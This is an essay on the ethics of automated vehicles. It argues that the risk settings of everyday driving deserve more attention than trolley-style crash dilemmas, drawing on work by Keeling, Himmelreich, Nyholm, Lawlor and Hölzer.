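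Even then, the two choices don't cause equal harm. If the pedestrian is 50 metres away, a car that brakes fully will hit them at about 59 km/h, whereas a car that uses all its grip to swerve will hit the wall at nearly 100 km/h. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes Rebecca Davnall's argument that a normally working car should always brake hard when it can't avoid a crash. "Always" may be too strong, but the example shows why braking is usually the better choice.

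Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, expect other road users to keep causing some unavoidable collisions. That seems right, but most of these collisions will not offer a choice between two known victims, and neither does Goodall's example of a bus that veers across a bridge. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, calls such cases plausible but grants, for the sake of argument, that automated vehicles will never meet a crash dilemma.

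### What simplified cases can teach

Keeling's main reply is that a case can be useful even if it never happens. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles take up no space, which is not true of any real gas, yet it describes how the pressure of many real gases changes with temperature. Crash dilemmas could similarly isolate one morally relevant feature of an action and show what difference it makes.

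In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated vehicle brakes, the crowd will die. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, the motorcyclist will die instead. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the vehicle would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the vehicle to brake, so it must matter whether a car does harm or only allows it. Keeling aimed the example at Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, who had called avoiding harm the main safety goal for any driver. They did not say that nothing else matters, so the example refutes a stronger claim than theirs.

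The distinction is also hard to apply to everyday driving. An automated vehicle between a truck and a small car has no neutral position in which it merely allows harm, because wherever it drives, it puts people on both sides at some risk. Other ideas from the trolley literature are easier to apply. Nyholm reports that Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White find useful distinctions there between people involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not. These distinctions help explain why a car may brake gently to protect a tailgater, but not if this means hitting a pedestrian.

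Himmelreich's fourth worry is that crash dilemmas assume certainty and rely on intuitions about strange cases. A real car can't determine with certainty whether a collision is unavoidable or what each manoeuvre will lead to. An answer to one dilemma may not hold if somebody is older or partly to blame. People's moral judgment is probably less reliable in situations unlike any they know. Himmelreich quotes Fried's conclusion that none of the principles from four decades of trolley problems can handle "garden-variety risk".

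Keeling answers the point about certainty with the standard theory of decisions under risk. Like Goodall's formula for choosing a path, the theory multiplies a score for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, but its scores cover everything that matters morally about the outcome. Uncertainty affects only the probabilities, so the car still needs the scores, and Keeling thinks dilemmas can show what should count towards them.

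This works only if the score for an outcome doesn't depend on how likely it was. Kamm's view of the speeding ambulance suggests that the score might depend on this, since she accepts the policy in advance but not once a pedestrian is in the ambulance's path. The number of deaths is the same either way, so the score would have to reflect how likely this particular pedestrian was to die at the time of the choice. We can't detect that dependence by studying a case in which every outcome is certain.

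Philosophers can put probabilities into their cases. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest a switch with an 80% chance of diverting the trolley. The philosopher Rob Lawlor describes a truck that appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, each passenger has a 36% chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian on the pavement. Lawlor argues that the car should not swerve, because pavements should be safe spaces and a 1% risk of death is far from negligible.

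That is a demanding conclusion, since swerving would cut the expected deaths from 1.8 to about 0.01. Lawlor does not specify what risk would be negligible, so a designer can't use the principle to decide how close to the kerb a car should drive, where the risk on each pass is tiny. Once a case includes probabilities, it is also no longer a crash dilemma in Himmelreich's sense. Lawlor's method of comparing carefully chosen cases is sound, but philosophers could apply it just as well to half-hidden crosswalks.

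### Rules, training and public opinion

The second worry is that dilemmas suit software with explicit rules, such as "hit the smaller group", but many engineers train neural networks instead. Keeling accepts this as a decisive objection to algorithms that take a description of a crash and return the permitted actions. Derek Leben's algorithm, for example, picks the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance of survival. But a dilemma can also help explain what makes an action right, and designers can use that explanation without programming it into the car.

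Basl and Behrends draw a different lesson from machine learning. They imagine two programmers arguing over how much of a car's training should cover unavoidable crashes. One wants to devote half the training to these crashes because the stakes are so high. The other would leave them out, because such training could make the car worse at ordinary driving or cause it to crash more often. Both want to save as many lives as possible. If the second programmer is right, the best car may sometimes hit five people instead of one, because training it to avoid this would cause more deaths elsewhere.

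The third worry is that dilemmas lead people to give a personal moral answer to a political question. Keeling replies that most people accept laws against theft and murder, which rest partly on moral arguments, so moral arguments can help here too. Keeling also denies that adding up people's preferences determines the right setting. But Nyholm points out that Himmelreich uses "social choice" loosely, to mean a deliberative search for agreement like the one Rawls described, so this part of the reply largely doesn't apply to Himmelreich's view.

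The third worry applies to everyday driving as well as to crash dilemmas. A crosswalk setting applies to a whole fleet, just as a crash setting does, and asking people how fast they would pass the van also invites a personal answer.

Surveys about dilemmas also have problems. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using dilemmas to validate a machine's decisions misapplies philosophical thought experiments. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair are more hopeful in their 2025 book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, which combines moral theory, public opinion and human rights. They suggest that their most important finding may be that most people prefer to protect the larger group, citing a study in which 81.6% of participants supposedly still wanted to save more lives when they could choose to treat both groups equally.

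In *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, Hölzer (2025) checked the study's supplementary material and found that the figures appear to be reversed. If so, 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% wanted to save more lives. In the same study, the share who favoured people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% once equal treatment was an option. Hölzer also notes that Paulo and Kirchmair set probabilities aside when they defend simplified cases, but later tell regulators that "probabilities matter".

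### Scale helps both sides

Engineers often dismiss crash dilemmas because they are rare. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* quotes Google engineer Andrew Chatham as saying that the company's cars had never had to choose between a baby stroller and a grandmother. Himmelreich rejects this argument. Over enough miles, even rare situations will occur, and the software will do something when they do.

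Freewheeling shows how rare dilemmas could add up, using an estimate it credits to Samuel Schwartz that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. At an invented rate of one dilemma every 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. A driving habit that causes one extra death every 10 billion miles would kill 1,200 people over the same distance. If scale is a reason to consider that habit important, it is also a reason to take the dilemmas seriously.

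The two numbers measure different things, though. Ending the habit would prevent all 1,200 deaths, whereas the 1,000 dilemmas are situations in which a car must choose whom to hit. When the choice is between one person and another, a better choice may be fairer but doesn't reduce the number of people hit. If every dilemma were between five people and one, and every car would otherwise have hit the five, a perfect rule would save 4,000 people a year. That would be a large benefit, but it rests on extreme assumptions, and tailgating is only one of many habits.

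Freewheeling also argues that dilemmas are less rare than they seem, because no sharp line separates them from ordinary driving. The writer's father once had to choose on an icy road between braking, which might have caused a fatal skid, and running over a rabbit. But the skid was only a possibility, so this isn't a crash dilemma in Himmelreich's sense. Counting such cases as dilemmas makes dilemmas more common by including the uncertainty that Himmelreich wants philosophers to study. Such cases aren't everyday driving either, since a crash is imminent. Emergencies with uncertain outcomes deserve separate attention, and probably more than crash dilemmas do.

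### What favours everyday driving?

One reason to put everyday driving first is the total harm at stake. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. If automated vehicles did all the driving and were ten times as safe, about 120,000 people would still die each year. Everyday settings that cut those deaths by 5% would save 6,000 people a year, more than a perfect rule for crash dilemmas would. This comparison depends on guesses about how often dilemmas arise and how many deaths better settings can prevent.

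A better reason is that designers can do more about everyday driving. In most crash dilemmas, the sensible answer seems to be to brake and stay in the lane. Hölzer recommends braking as the default because swerving adds risks that a car can't yet estimate well, such as how other drivers will react or whether it will roll over after leaving the road. UN Regulation 157 already lets a car swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with another road user in the car's predicted path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz, which might welcome a simple rule, but Lawlor reaches much the same rule on moral grounds. If they are right, more study of dilemmas will rarely change what a car should do.

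Basl and Behrends warn that training for dilemmas could also do harm. If one dilemma occurred every 12 billion miles and the training saved four lives in each, it would be worthwhile only if it caused less than one extra death per 3 billion miles of other driving. At the American rate of one road death per 74 million miles, a 2.5% increase in deaths would cancel the benefit.

A car's everyday settings also affect how often it faces dilemmas. A car that passes the parked van at 30 km/h will seldom have to choose between hitting a child and hitting a wall. Nyholm mentions the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whom to save when there was only one lifeboat and asked why nobody had provided more. Her response evades the puzzle, but it is useful to a ship designer, who can prevent the dilemma by providing more lifeboats.

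The last possible reason to focus on everyday driving is that it has been neglected, which strengthens the case only if the subject already matters. This reason was stronger in 2018 than it is now. Engineers have since built software that distributes everyday risk, and researchers have asked thousands of people where a car should drive in its lane. But Hölzer found in 2025 that the literature still concentrates on crashes.

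Defenders of crash dilemmas make more modest claims than the titles of their articles suggest. Keeling includes everyday driving in the question of what values software should reflect, and thinks that other issues, such as the risks of the transition to automated vehicles, need at least as much attention as dilemmas. Nyholm recommends combining several methods and dividing the work among researchers. Nyholm also thinks comparing real crashes with trolley cases is useful, even if it only shows what the trolley cases leave out. That is a good reason for some philosophers to keep studying dilemmas, but not for dilemmas to dominate the field.

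### Is it only engineering?

An engineer might agree with all this and still see no need for ethics. Car makers already rate how severe a hazard is, how often it arises and how well people can control it. If a team finds a way to detect children earlier without making anything else worse, nobody has grounds to object, and the change needs no ethical review. Much of the work on everyday driving consists of improvements of this kind.

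The objection fails when a change helps some people and harms others. In the earlier example of a fleet passing cyclists, moving the cars 10 centimetres away saved six cyclists but led to the deaths of four car occupants. An engineer who makes the change because fewer people die in total is applying a moral principle. It may be the right principle, but crash tests can't show that it is, or how many seconds of delay are worth a life.

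Another example, which Hölzer gives from an engineer's perspective, is that cars detect children less reliably than adults, partly because sensors have more trouble with small objects. Better data and training may therefore not close the gap, and Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Engineers can measure the gap, but whether every car should drive more slowly near schools until it closes depends on how much delay people should accept to protect children.

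In the interview with Justice Everywhere, Himmelreich said that the technical problems of self-driving cars are also ethical ones, though people often don't see them that way. Engineers can do the ethical work while they solve the technical problems. A team that moves its cars 10 centimetres farther from cyclists should record that it expects four more car occupants to die, and why it thinks the change is justified.
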